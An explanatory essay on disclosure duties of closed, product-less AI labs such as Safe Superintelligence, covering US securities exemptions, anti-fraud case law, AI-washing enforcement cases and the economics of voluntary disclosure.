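# What closed AI labs must disclose to investors, regulators and the public

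## Closed AI labs and who wants information from them

A closed AI lab is a research organisation that withholds its methods and results from outsiders, whether or not it sells a product. Its opposite, an open research organisation, publishes enough (papers, code, data or the models themselves) for outsiders to check its work. Securities law, contract law and a few new AI statutes govern what a closed lab must disclose, but none of them makes secrecy about research unlawful in itself.

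The clearest case is Safe Superintelligence, an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple. They planned to release nothing but a superintelligence, which TIME explained as the industry's term for a hypothetical system smarter than humans. In its founding statement, the company promised "one goal and one product" and said that having no product cycles would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by GZERO Media, that the company "will not do anything else up until then". A lab with this plan has no customers or sales figures, the two things outsiders most often use to judge a technology company's work.

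Investors funded SSI anyway. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, lists three rounds: $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion, and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold in the seven months between the first two rounds, while the company showed the public nothing.

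Even these sums are uncertain. Nvidia and SSI announced their deal without financial terms. Bloomberg reported the $5 billion figure, and *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) then attributed it to a person briefed on the deal. More than half of SSI's roughly $8 billion therefore rests on unnamed sources. Reported totals also differ; the Israeli business paper Globes, for example, gave $7 billion. Nobody has reported a new valuation since April 2025. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) described a company with no product, no revenue and a $32 billion valuation, but that valuation was already fifteen months old.

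Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has given the public a website, a few short notices and a joint press release with Nvidia. According to FutureSearch's profile, SSI had released no model, product or paper as of 25 November 2026. On 14 November, FutureSearch (2026) noted that SSI's updates page had carried nothing new since the Nvidia deal.

Rumours have filled some of the gap. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides holds shares in SSI, said that the lab's first language model was days away. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) repeated this, along with a theory from unnamed experts that the model could keep learning while it read a document. No launch followed. FutureSearch recorded more unconfirmed rumours from October. Sutskever has left open the possibility of an earlier release, acknowledging in November 2025 that even a lab heading straight for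 superintelligence would probably release its work gradually. FutureSearch nonetheless put the chance of any release before 2027 at 3%, and the chance of no release by the end of 2028 at 40%. These are forecasts of SSI's behaviour, and an investor can learn very little from them about what the lab has developed.

### What "closed" can mean

People use the word for labs that have little in common, and it helps to ask what exactly a lab is keeping back.

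A closed lab may withhold only a model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training has set. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines. DeepMind never released the weights of AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program, but its 2017 paper in *Nature* explained the method well enough for volunteers to build their own version, Leela Zero, and confirm that the method worked.

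A lab may also keep its methods secret. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI published test scores but withheld the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders could not rebuild GPT-4, but thousands paid to use it, ran their own tests and published what they found.

SSI goes further and keeps secret whether it has any results. In the joint release from Nvidia (2026), Sutskever said that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up", but the release named no experiment, finding or system. Apart from insiders and investors such as Nvidia, which looked at the research before investing, nobody knows what there is to test.

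The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, is among the most open AI labs. It publishes the weights, training data, code and training snapshots of its OLMo language models, so anyone can look up what a model learned from and retrain it. Releasing only the weights discloses less. Reflection AI, a start-up, released its first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, in October 2026. Outsiders can run the model, but they cannot tell from the weights alone what data it was trained on.

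Sutskever treated some of these positions as the same when he defended SSI's policy in September 2024. "At this point, all AI companies are not open-sourcing their primary work," he said in Reuters' *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024), adding that this was also true of SSI, though it might share some of its safety research. His remark was roughly fair about the leading companies' methods, but it ignores the difference between a company that hides how its model works and one that gives outsiders no model to examine. SSI has not yet published any of its safety research.

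The label "closed" also describes individual projects better than whole companies. Anthropic sells its Claude models to anyone, but for a time outsiders had to judge its unreleased model Mythos from leaks and expert opinion. FutureSearch expects them to judge SSI the same way.

### The labs without products

SSI is one of several AI labs that are worth more than a billion dollars and have little or nothing to sell. Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist who was the Allen Institute's first chief executive, counted twelve of them in 2026. Together they had raised about $30 billion at a combined valuation of about $127 billion, before Nvidia's $5 billion for SSI. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded, accounts for more than half of the $30 billion.

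Investors have continued to put large sums into AI start-ups. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 and Humans&, which wants to build AI that helps people collaborate, raised $480 million in January 2026, according to a news story reposted by the blogger Low (2026). Mirendil launched in June 2026 with $200 million and had raised $1 billion more by November, as Rojas reported in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (2026). In September, Emulate, a start-up from former Google DeepMind researchers, was in talks to raise up to $700 million, according to Dina's *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (2026). On 2 December, Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop announced that it had raised $1.2 billion in a seed round, which is normally a start-up's small first investment, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises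 $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026).

Not all of these labs are closed. A lab can have nothing to sell and still disclose information about its work, although SSI has no product and discloses nothing. Some labs are already leaving the list as they develop products. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* notes that two of Etzioni's twelve have since released their own models, Thinking Machines with Inkling and Reflection with Beam 1.0. Mirendil has a system of AI agents in an invitation-only trial, according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026).

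Etzioni argues that experienced investors are betting on the founders' CVs and hoping for another OpenAI, which went seven years without a consumer product before ChatGPT made it one of the most valuable companies in the world. He calculates that a single winner would have to be worth something like $1.3 trillion, because early investors aim for ten times their money and most of the twelve companies will probably return nothing. As counterexamples to OpenAI, he cites companies that raised large sums on a founder's name and disappointed: Magic Leap ($3.5 billion), Quibi ($1.75 billion) and Inflection AI ($1.5 billion), whose team Microsoft hired away in 2024.

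OpenAI is a weaker precedent for a lab like SSI than it seems. During those seven years OpenAI published its research, including the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers, and from 2020 it sold other companies access to GPT-3. An investor in 2021 could read the papers, try the model and hire an expert to look for faults in both. Someone who invests in SSI because of OpenAI's history doesn't have comparable evidence about SSI.

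### Who wants to know, and what

Investors want to know whether the lab will make money. If it has no sales, they need to know whether the research works, how long the lab's cash will last and whether a rival will get there first. Founders do not always answer these questions. Etzioni cites a report by the journalist Derek Thompson in which an investor called a pitch by Mira Murati, the head of Thinking Machines, the most absurd they had sat through, because Murati "couldn't answer any questions" about what the company was building. Existing shareholders may also lack this information. According to an unsourced estimate in Globes, some of SSI's backers, who include Nvidia, Alphabet and Sequoia, were pressing Sutskever to show progress.

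Investors also differ in how much they need to know. Nvidia holds shares in nine of Etzioni's twelve labs and sells chips to the industry. Globes thought SSI would probably pay back Nvidia's investment by buying its processors. A supplier like Nvidia can therefore profit even if a lab's research fails, unlike a pension fund holding the same shares. The British government's Sovereign AI fund has also invested public money in Ineffable Intelligence, a London lab without a product, so taxpayers have a financial interest in the lab but almost no access to the information an investor would get.

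Employees who take part of their pay in shares are more exposed than other investors because they hold shares in only one company, which also employs them. They know more about the research than any outside shareholder, but often less about the finances: what their shares would sell for, who gets paid before them if the company is sold, and what happens to their shares if they leave.

Donors get no shares or profits, but they want to know whether the organisation still pursues the purpose they gave money for. This is harder to check at a closed lab than at an open research organisation, whose output they can read. OpenAI began in 2015 as a donation-funded non-profit and later built one of the world's largest businesses, so donors to an AI lab have good reason to ask who controls it and what could change its mission.

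A regulator wants to know whether the lab is dangerous, which has little to do with its share price. The useful facts are which models the lab has trained, what they can do, what the safety tests found, how well the lab guards the weights and what has gone wrong. A lab that releases nothing can still be dangerous, because its staff can use a powerful model inside the company and a thief can steal an unreleased one.

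The public did not choose to back a closed lab, gets no return if it succeeds, and would share the harm if a powerful system went badly wrong. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) promised in its founding statement to make its systems more capable as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it is keeping that promise, or exactly what it means. When Reuters asked Sutskever in 2024 how SSI would decide what counts as safe, he said this would take significant research and that he had no definitive answers yet. That was candid, and reasonable for a three-month-old company, but SSI is now more than two years old and has still not published an answer.

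These interests can conflict. Suppose a training run produces a far more capable model than the lab expected. Shareholders would be delighted, but a regulator would have reason to contact the lab the same day. A full public account might help both, but it would also help competitors and criminals, which is one reason labs give for disclosing so little.

### Wanting to know and having a right to know

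A lab is not obliged to disclose a fact just because someone has a good reason to want it. People arguing about AI secrecy often miss this, because "the lab should have told us" can mean any of four things.

A **duty to speak** requires a lab to disclose something even if nobody asks. California, for example, requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer is one that trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

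A **duty not to mislead** lets a lab stay silent but applies to anything it does say. If a lab tells an investor that its model came top in a coding test without mentioning that the model had seen the answers in training, it has told a half-truth, which is a statement that is correct but misleading because of what it leaves out.

A **promise made by contract** applies only to the people who signed it. If a lab agrees to show its lead investor the results of every large training run, a journalist or a smaller shareholder gains no right to see them.

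Finally, some claims to information are **moral claims with no law behind them**. People may feel that a lab owes them the results when it tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. They may be right, but where no statute requires publication, they can't enforce that claim in court.

SSI shows how unevenly these duties fall. It has billions of dollars but no revenue, so unless an affiliate's sales count towards the total, it stays below California's $500 million revenue threshold however much computing power it buys. The duty not to mislead also has little effect on a company that says almost nothing, though it still covers the few claims SSI makes, such as that its research is worth scaling. That leaves contracts, which favour people with something to withhold. An investor can refuse to send money until the lab answers. A job candidate with other offers can also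 hold out for answers, but has less leverage. A regulator has whatever powers the legislature has granted, and a member of the public can only ask.

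## What a private lab must tell investors when it raises money

An American company that sells shares must either register the sale with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. To register, it must publish a prospectus covering its accounts, business and risks. A closed lab would rather not publish one, and it can usually avoid this through a private placement, an exempt sale to selected investors.

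### Selling shares without a prospectus

The exemption comes from Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933. It exists for sophisticated investors who do not need the protections of registration, according to *Firm Guidance Private Placement Filings* by FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. But no rule defines exactly who counts as sophisticated, or when a private sale becomes a public one. To give companies more certainty, the SEC wrote Rule 506(b) of Regulation D. A sale that meets the rule's conditions is exempt.

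Under the conditions in the SEC's *Private Placements* (2024), a company may raise any amount from any number of accredited investors, as long as it does not advertise. Individuals are accredited if they have a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home, or an income above $200,000 a year ($300,000 for a couple). Banks, funds and most large companies qualify too. The SEC has not adjusted these sums since 1982, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's memo *The SEC's Ambitious Deregulatory Rulemaking Agenda* (2026). Prices have more than tripled since then, so many people now qualify who would not have in 1982.

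A company may also sell to up to 35 people who are not accredited, if they or an adviser know enough about finance to judge the investment. It must give these buyers financial statements, a disclosure document and any information it gives accredited investors. It doesn't have to give accredited investors any specific documents, so a lab that wants to put as little as possible in writing can sell only to them. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin Private Placements Under Regulation D* warns buyers that they may lack information that would help them judge whether the price is fair.

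The SEC's *Exempt Offerings* (2024) describes a variant, Rule 506(c), that lets a company advertise the offering if every buyer is accredited and the company takes reasonable steps to verify this. A lab that avoids publicity has little use for this option.

The company must file a notice called Form D within 15 days after the first investor is legally committed to buy. Anyone can read the form on EDGAR, the SEC's online database. According to the National Law Review, it gives the company's name, address, state of incorporation and industry, and names its directors and executives. The company can choose whether to disclose its revenue range. The form also gives the amount on offer, the amount sold so far and the number of investors. It leaves out the valuation, the accounts, the technology and the buyers' names.

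BETA Technologies, which makes electric aircraft, filed both kinds of document in September 2025. Its *SEC Filings* lists a five-page Form D filed on 12 September and a 713-page registration statement filed on 29 September for a public share sale.

For a lab like SSI, whose largest reported investment is known from unnamed sources, a Form D can at least confirm how much money came in, but it goes out of date quickly. According to the SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice* (2017), a company does not have to amend the form when its revenue, number of investors or amount sold changes, or when the total offering amount grows by 10% or less. Once the offering ends, the company does not have to amend the form for any later changes.

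Some private sales don't require a Form D. Companies must file one if they rely on Rule 504, Rule 506 or Section 4(a)(5), so a lab could stay off EDGAR by relying directly on Section 4(a)(2). It would then lose the certainty of Rule 506 and the rule's protection from state registration requirements. If anyone challenged the sale, the lab would also have to show that its buyers had access to the sort of information a prospectus contains. These drawbacks matter little when the only buyer is a company like Nvidia, which can insist on seeing the research anyway.

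The SEC wants to let more people into these sales. On 30 September 2026 it asked for public comment on treating people as accredited if they pass an exam or hold a credential such as an accountant's licence (SEC, 2026). Nobody can qualify in these ways yet. *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets* (Hunter, 2026) describes a two-hour exam with about 75 multiple-choice questions, costing about $100. Anyone aged 18 or over could sit it, and a pass would last ten years.

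Today an accountant who earns $90,000 can usually join a Rule 506(b) sale only as one of the 35 non-accredited investors allowed, and the lab must then give the accountant financial statements. If the accountant's licence conferred accredited status, the accountant could buy shares more easily, but as a side effect the lab would no longer have to provide any documents.

Other changes are less advanced. Cleary Gottlieb mentions a suggestion to let non-accredited investors put a small amount into private placements, perhaps up to 10% of their income each year. The INVEST Act, a bill the House of Representatives sent to the Senate, would exempt some start-up promotional events from the advertising restrictions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

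### When staff or shareholders become numerous

Labs often pay people partly in shares, and the law treats those as sales too. Rule 701 exempts them from registration, but paragraph (e) requires extra disclosure if a lab sells its staff more than $10 million of shares in any 12 months. According to eCFR's *Exemption for offers and sales of securities*, the government's online text of the rule, the lab must then give staff, a reasonable time before the sale, a summary of the share plan, information about the risks of the investment, and financial statements no more than 180 days old. Options count towards the $10 million on the day the lab grants them, at their exercise price, but the lab can wait to deliver the documents until a reasonable time before the employee exercises the options.

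Ten million dollars is about 0.03% of SSI at its last reported valuation of $32 billion, so a few senior hires could put a similar lab over that threshold.

The SEC issued new guidance on Rule 701 on 6 March 2026, as DLA Piper's *SEC issues new and revised guidance related to Rule 701* (2026) reports. SEC staff explained that a company that sells more than $10 million of securities in a 12-month period without making the required disclosure loses the exemption for the entire offering in that period, including sales made before it reached the limit. A lab therefore has good reason to prepare the documents early.

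These will be the only accounts of the company that many employees ever see. Employees still may not learn much about the research, because the rule requires information about risks but has no separate category for technical results. It also doesn't require the lab to publish anything.

Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires some private companies to publish reports. According to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), a company with more than $10 million in assets must register a class of shares once that class has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors. The company must then publish annual and quarterly reports, certified by its chief executive and chief financial officer, and report major events, often within four business days. A lab in this position discloses about as much as a listed company, even if it has never sold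 shares to the public.

Few closed labs are likely to reach that number. The count leaves out people who received their shares under a staff compensation plan, and an investment fund normally counts as one holder however many people invest in it. SSI, for example, has far more than $10 million, but its reported backers are a few funds and companies. Until Congress raised the limit in 2012, it was 500 holders, accredited or not, and it helped push Google and Facebook towards listing. A House bill of June 2025, H.R. 4130, would weaken the limit further by leaving large institutional investors out of the count, according to the Congressional Record.

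### What the fraud rule requires

A lab can therefore raise billions of dollars from accredited investors without having to give them any documents, but it must still tell them the truth. When the SEC sued the head of YouPlus, a machine-learning start-up, in 2020, Erin Schneider, then head of the agency's San Francisco office, said that private companies must be truthful when they sell shares, according to The Trusted Professional's *SEC Files Fraud Charges Against CEO of Machine Learning Company*.

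Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, covers private sales as well as public ones. Its paragraph (b) prohibits untrue statements of material fact. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission makes what the speaker did say misleading. An investor who sues under this paragraph has to prove all of the following:

- The lab made a false or misleading statement, and the fact at issue was material.
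- The speaker knew the statement was misleading, or was reckless about it. Lawyers call this state of mind "scienter", and an honest mistake falls short of it.
- The statement had a connection with a purchase or sale of shares. Someone who heard the claim and decided not to invest cannot sue.
- The investor relied on the statement. On a stock exchange, courts can presume this, because the market price reflects public information. An investor in a private round normally has to show that they heard or read the claim and acted on it.
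- The investor lost money.
- The loss came from the thing that the statement concealed. If the lab lied about its research but failed because a rival bought up all the chips, the lie may not have caused the loss.

The SEC has less to prove than an investor who sues, since it does not have to show reliance or loss. It can also use Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which covers sellers who obtain money through misleading statements and requires the SEC to prove only negligence.

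### Why a lab may stay silent

The leading decision on whether a company's silence can be securities fraud is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% cap on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that SEC rules required Macquarie to disclose a known threat to its revenue and that failing to do so was fraud.

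The Court unanimously disagreed. It held that an investor cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a "pure omission", in which a company says nothing, even where another rule requires disclosure. The investor must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court relied on the rule's wording, which refers to "statements made", and contrasted it with the law on registration statements, under which leaving out a required fact is enough for liability. A private lab is in a stronger position than Macquarie was, because the rule on known threats to revenue does not apply to it.

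A company cannot always stay silent. The Court noted that the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules, and left open whether the parts of Rule 10b-5 that cover fraudulent schemes apply to pure omissions. A company also risks liability if it stays silent while buying shares from people who know less than it does. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a private skincare company, alleging that it bought back employees' shares at low prices without telling them that outside investors had valued the company far higher. A lab that bought shares from its researchers the week after a secret breakthrough could face a similar case.

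Once the lab talks about a subject, it has to include enough information to avoid misleading investors, as the SEC tells companies that use Rule 506. For example, a promotional video from the electric-truck maker Nikola showed a prototype moving along a road. The truck was rolling downhill, but viewers would have thought it was driving under its own power.

### Material facts and honest opinions

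A half-truth breaks the rule only if the missing fact is material. The Supreme Court set the test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders should have been told before voting on a takeover. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important or, equivalently, would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a lower standard, which would have covered anything an investor might find important, because companies afraid of liability would then overwhelm shareholders with trivial information.

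At a lab without sales or a product the total mix is small, so each research result matters more.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied the *TSC* test to Rule 10b-5 and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude. Basic, an industrial company, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was holding them. A merger matters so much to a small company that talks can be material long before agreement is certain. Similarly, a research result that will probably come to nothing can be material because it would make the lab hugely valuable if it held up.

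Results from a few training runs can be material to investors even though they are rarely statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of the cold remedy Zicam argued that it had received too few reports of users losing their sense of smell for the reports to be statistically significant. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to make statistical significance the test for materiality, because investors, like doctors, often act on weaker evidence.

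Founders also talk a great deal about what they believe. The main case on opinions is *Omnicare* (2015), which concerned a pharmacy company's stated belief that its contracts with drug makers were lawful. An honest opinion does not become an untrue statement because it later proves wrong, the Court held. It can still get the speaker into trouble if:

- the speaker did not really believe it;
- it contained a false fact, as in "we believe our model is the best because we trained it on twice as much data", when the lab did no such thing;
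- the speaker left out facts about the basis for the opinion, and a reasonable investor would have assumed something different. The Court's own example was a company that declares its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

However, investors cannot expect every fact known to the company to support its opinion. *Omnicare* was about prospectus liability, but appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5. Sutskever's statement that SSI has research "worthy of scaling up" looks like such an opinion. It would be misleading if he did not believe it, or if it lacked the basis investors would expect from a leading scientist.

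### One result, told four ways

Suppose a lab has invented a training method and compared it with transformers, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. The new method generalised better (roughly, did better on problems unlike those in its training data) in only one of five runs. The founder knows all five results and is about to meet investors.

**The founder says nothing about results.** The pitch covers the team, the budget and the plan to buy computers. Under *Macquarie*, this silence is a pure omission, so the investors have no claim under Rule 10b-5(b). If an investor asks about experiments, the founder can decline to answer, but replying that "everything has worked so far" would be a lie.

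**The founder says that the method "generalises better than transformers".** This is probably a half-truth. One real result supports it, but an investor would take it to mean that the method usually beats transformers, and it usually did not. The founder could call it sales talk, which courts tend to forgive when it is vague ("our technology is revolutionary"), but a comparison with a named rival design on something the lab has measured is much harder to excuse.

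A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the four failures are likely to be material. Suppose the lab would be worth $40 billion if the method worked at scale and $1 billion if it did not. An investor who hears only the claim might give the method a 60% chance of working, which makes the lab worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 1 = $24.4 billion. After hearing about the failed runs, the same investor might lower the chance to 15%, which makes the lab worth 0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 1 = $6.85 billion. Courts do not require a calculation like this, but a difference of more than $17 billion is hard to dismiss as immaterial. An investor who had already read the logs of all five runs, however, could hardly show that the claim deceived them.

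A founder who discloses the failures along with the claim might say, "It beat the transformer in one run out of five, and we don't yet know why." This statement is safe if it is complete. It would still mislead investors if the lab had left thirty earlier experiments out of the count, or had tried twelve tests and reported only the one where its method won, and the precise numbers would make it more convincing.

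A founder who tells investors "we believe this method will generalise better than transformers" has a reasonable defence if the belief is sincere, since investors expect founders to be optimistic. But the statement can still mislead investors about the evidence behind it. Adding "and our experiments bear this out" would create the same risk as stating the claim as fact. So would failing to mention a memo in which the lab's chief scientist concluded that the one good run was a software error. A careful founder would add that results so far are mixed.

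The sentence that is best for the lab legally is also the most useful to investors, because it states the number of runs. But saying nothing is just as lawful, and it doesn't hurt the lab unless investors decide not to invest.

### How false AI claims came to light

Lawyers use the term "AI-washing" for exaggerated claims about AI. Nisli (2026) argues that the AI label has become a pricing mechanism, so a start-up's valuation rises as its claims grow. The SEC has brought several cases over such claims. The closest to a private lab's situation is its case against Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate.

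Albert Saniger raised more than $42 million for Nate between 2019 and 2022 by telling investors that its shopping app used AI to complete purchases by itself, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). According to the allegations summarized in the law firm Quinn Emanuel's memo *The First Real Test*, Saniger claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%, but the true automation rate was "effectively zero", and contractors in the Philippines, and later in Romania, entered the orders by hand. He also allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that tracked automation and had staff prioritize investors' orders so that the app would seem to run smoothly when investors tried it.

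In June 2022 a news article questioned Nate's use of AI, and the company collapsed about a year later. The SEC and federal prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025, and he pleaded not guilty. The cases were still at an early stage when Quinn Emanuel described them in mid-2026, with a hearing in the criminal case due on 5 November. Quinn Emanuel calls this the first AI-disclosure case to move towards trial instead of settling.

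Presto Automation sold restaurants an AI system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC found that Presto had presented another company's technology as its own, and had claimed that its later system removed the need for human order-takers when most orders still needed a person. Presto settled in January 2025 and paid no penalty, partly because it was short of money and had cooperated. Much of the truth was already public by then, because Presto was a listed company and its 2023 filings had mentioned the off-site workers who helped with most orders.

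Delphia, an investment adviser, said it used AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". SEC examiners inspected the firm in 2021 and learned that it had not built the system it advertised. Delphia settled for $225,000 in March 2024, and another adviser, Global Predictions, paid $175,000 over its own claims about AI. Both cases rested on rules for investment advisers, so they are weaker guides to what a lab may tell its shareholders.

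The most recent case against a private AI company was settled on 26 August 2026. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people, mostly in small sums, for an online marketplace for AI products. It forecast revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 and advertised as many as 25 "partnerships" and a waiting list of customers. The marketplace never became commercially viable, the partnerships were not enforceable, and there was no waiting list. The company's valuation, which passed $200 million, was its founder's estimate.

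The SEC alleged negligence under Section 17(a)(2), so it did not have to show that Archil Cheishvili, the founder, meant to deceive anyone. Without admitting the allegations, Cheishvili agreed, subject to court approval, to repay $50,000 plus $9,184.53 in interest and to pay a $50,000 penalty. The SEC did not say what prompted its investigation, though it thanked FINRA for help.

C-Hear, a software company, told investors that third parties were testing its product and that the federal government had tried and failed to hack it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Software Company, Ex-CEO Hit With SEC Investor Fraud Suit* (2026). In a February 2026 case, the SEC alleges that neither claim was true. The case involved ordinary software, but an AI lab might be tempted to do what the SEC alleges.

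These cases are mostly about things people can count or check, such as orders, customers and contracts. None depended on whether a research result was reliable, so there is little guidance on how a court would treat the imaginary lab's five runs. Reporters, examiners and mandatory filings helped to expose Nate, Delphia and Presto. A closed lab without a product mostly lacks these checks, because it has no users to talk to a reporter, no routine SEC inspections and no annual report. If such a lab misled its investors, its own staff would probably be the first to know.

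### Whether investors need more protection

The argument against requiring more disclosure in private placements is that the buyers can protect themselves. Nvidia can send engineers to examine a lab's work, and a venture fund can demand regular reports or refuse to invest. A fund also spreads its money over many companies and expects most of them to fail. Making the lab publish what these investors learn privately would help its competitors, which would hurt the investors too because they own part of the lab. Some politicians think the current rules are already too protective. PYMNTS reported that French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, argued that the rules exclude knowledgeable investors simply for not being rich.

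This argument is persuasive for Nvidia. It is less persuasive for a fund competing for a place in a popular round, which may lose the deal if it asks too many questions. It hardly applies to employees, who negotiate alone with the company that pays them. Rule 701(e) reflects this to some extent by giving employees financial statements and risk information that a billionaire buying the same shares has no right to.

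Pension savers may also gain stakes in these companies. A presidential order aims to open workplace 401(k) retirement plans to private investments, and Cleary Gottlieb notes that the Labor Department has proposed legal protection for the people who run those plans. Savers would generally invest through a fund, without dealing with the lab directly. They would depend on the fund manager to ask questions and to put a fair value on shares that rarely trade. The SEC's staff warned about such valuations, mainly of private loans, two days before the agency proposed wider access. Hunter points out that if a fund values its holdings too highly, new investors overpay. Even a conscientious manager would have little information about a lab like SSI.

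More securities disclosure would do little for people who never invest. Materiality depends on what matters to investors, so a harm to outsiders counts only if it is likely to cost the company money. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) studied companies that already report to the SEC. They used language models to sort 1,901 AI incidents by type of risk, then compared them with what the companies responsible disclosed before and after each incident. In half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after.

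Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. Even these figures favour the companies, because a general sentence about the right kind of risk could count as disclosure. If SSI had to file the same reports, the public would see its accounts and probably a warning that its research might fail, but would be much less likely to learn how its systems could affect people who aren't shareholders.

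## How to judge a lab whose research is withheld

A buyer cannot tell what information is worth without seeing it, but has less reason to pay after seeing it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a "fundamental paradox". Investors in closed labs face the same problem. If a lab's secret is a training method that fits on two pages, a founder who explains it to ten venture funds has given it away to investors who may also own shares in rival labs.

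Legal protection is limited. Arrow doubted that any law could make information fully ownable, because using it reveals part of it and staff carry it to their next employer. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) point out in *NDAI Agreements* that a confidentiality agreement helps only after the information has been copied, and that the lab must then notice the copying, prove it and sue. Some founders prefer not to talk at all. The paper cites a 2009 study of 1,600 start-ups by Dushnitsky and Shaver, who found that many investments never happen because the founder may fear imitation.

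Arrow suggested that a buyer who can't inspect information before buying it may rely on the average past value of that class of information. An investor who does this with AI labs would price a new lab like earlier ones with famous founders. That price will be too low for a lab with a breakthrough and too high for one without.

### When silence is a bad sign

An investor may reasonably wonder why a lab that could show good results doesn't. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained this suspicion with a box that holds up to 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can say nothing or state a minimum, but cannot lie. Buyers who hear "at least six" conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a seller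 who says nothing has an empty box. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to disclose the exact number. Economists call this "unraveling". Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly concluded that buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

The argument works only if buyers can easily check a disclosure and the seller loses nothing by making it. Under those conditions, SSI's decision to withhold its research would mean that it has nothing. Grossman contrasted apples, which anyone can count, with a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers. Explaining the contribution to a patient might take four years of medical school, while "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is quick to say but impossible to check. A lab with a new theory of learning has a problem more like the doctor's.

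Disclosure can also be costly, mainly because competitors can use the information, as Zhu explains in the teaching slides *Verrecchia (1983)*. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia's result that the higher the fixed cost of disclosing, the better the news must be before a firm discloses it.

A simplified example shows how much the cost of disclosure matters. Suppose that labs' results are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that disclosure costs 10. If all labs worth less than some value *t* stay silent, investors will pay *t*/2 for a silent lab, the average value of that group. A lab worth exactly *t* does equally well disclosing or staying silent, so *t* − 10 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 20. Silence is still a bad sign, since it means the lab is worth less than 20. If disclosure costs 30, *t* rises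 to 60 and silent labs are worth 30 on average. At a cost of 50 or more, no lab discloses, and investors learn nothing from silence.

Publishing a good result probably hurts a lab more than publishing a poor one, because competitors copy methods that work. The labs with the strongest reasons to withhold their research may therefore include the best ones.

How much a lab loses by disclosing a method also depends on who sees it. Publishing the method gives it to every competitor, but a lab can show it to one investor's expert under a confidentiality agreement. SSI's silence towards the public is therefore weak evidence against its research. If a lab refused to let any serious investor's expert see any of its work, that would be much stronger evidence.

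Many people don't infer that withheld information is bad news, even when that inference is justified. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a game in which one player could disclose or withhold private information and another had to guess it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. On average, the informed players had correctly predicted this.

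### Six checks and how a lab can game them

An investor can begin with evidence that involves no secrets and ask for more as the two sides get closer to a deal.

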